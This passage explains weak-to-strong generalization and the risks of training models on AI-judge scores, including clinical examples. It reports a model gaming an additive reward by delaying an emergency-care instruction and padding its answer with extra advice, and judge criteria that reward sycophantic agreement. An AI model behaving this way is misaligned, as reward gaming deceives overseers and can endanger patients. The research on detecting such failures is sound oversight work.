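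Let *W* be the weak supervisor's accuracy, *S* that of the strong model trained on its labels, and *C* that of the strong model trained on correct labels. The share of the gap that the strong model recovers is

(*S* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*).

If the three accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. A model that copied all of its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

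GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a much earlier model. GPT-4 had probably already learned a lot about these tasks from its original training text and used the weak labels mainly to identify the task. Reward models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, which is discouraging for RLHF because it depends on them.

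The strong models copied some of their supervisors' errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, a sign of shared errors. When the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Larger models copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did not help on every task. The researchers warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate, because those models will have learned so much about people.

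According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a strong model inherits its supervisor's errors when it can represent them and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. For example, a supervisor who makes random errors on 10% of X-rays may be better than one who makes systematic errors on 5%.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors with systematic biases and proposes retraining the strong model on the cases where it is most confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead proposes learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust, and reports recovering nearly all of the gap. Both approaches could fail if the strong model is confidently wrong in the same way as its supervisor.

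### Training on scores from AI judges

Many developers now replace some human ratings with scores from an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers against written criteria. This makes ratings cheap, but the wording of the criteria can introduce new errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

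They then trained copies of a small model with judges that either emphasized or suppressed each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judges emphasized the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, but 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that judges often miss omissions. In their example, a program that drafts notes of doctors' appointments leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria do not cover follow-up instructions, the note may pass, and training on the judge's scores could make such omissions more common. Even explicit criteria may not prevent this. In one study they cite, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete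 note from the same note with a fact removed. High agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness if unsafe notes are rare, since a judge that passes every note will still agree with clinicians about most of them.

Another study cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues shows how a model can exploit such scores. The reward added up points for separate items in a medical consultation, so the model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The study did not measure harm to patients.

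Developers have trained several clinical models on judges' scores. These models improved on benchmarks, and two of the reports also include ratings by clinicians who did not know which system had produced each answer. But none of the studies that Abou Mrad and colleagues reviewed prospectively compares training on judges' labels with training on clinicians' labels, using clinical measures independent of the judge. The closest study compared physician-revised grading criteria with automatically drafted ones, and tested the results only on benchmarks.

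They propose training two copies of the same model on the same cases, with the same number of labels and amount of computing. One copy would learn from the AI judge and the other from clinicians or an independent panel that had settled disagreements. Before the test, the researchers would decide how much worse the first copy could perform and still be acceptable. Clinicians who had no part in building the judge would then assess both copies on new cases without knowing which was which.
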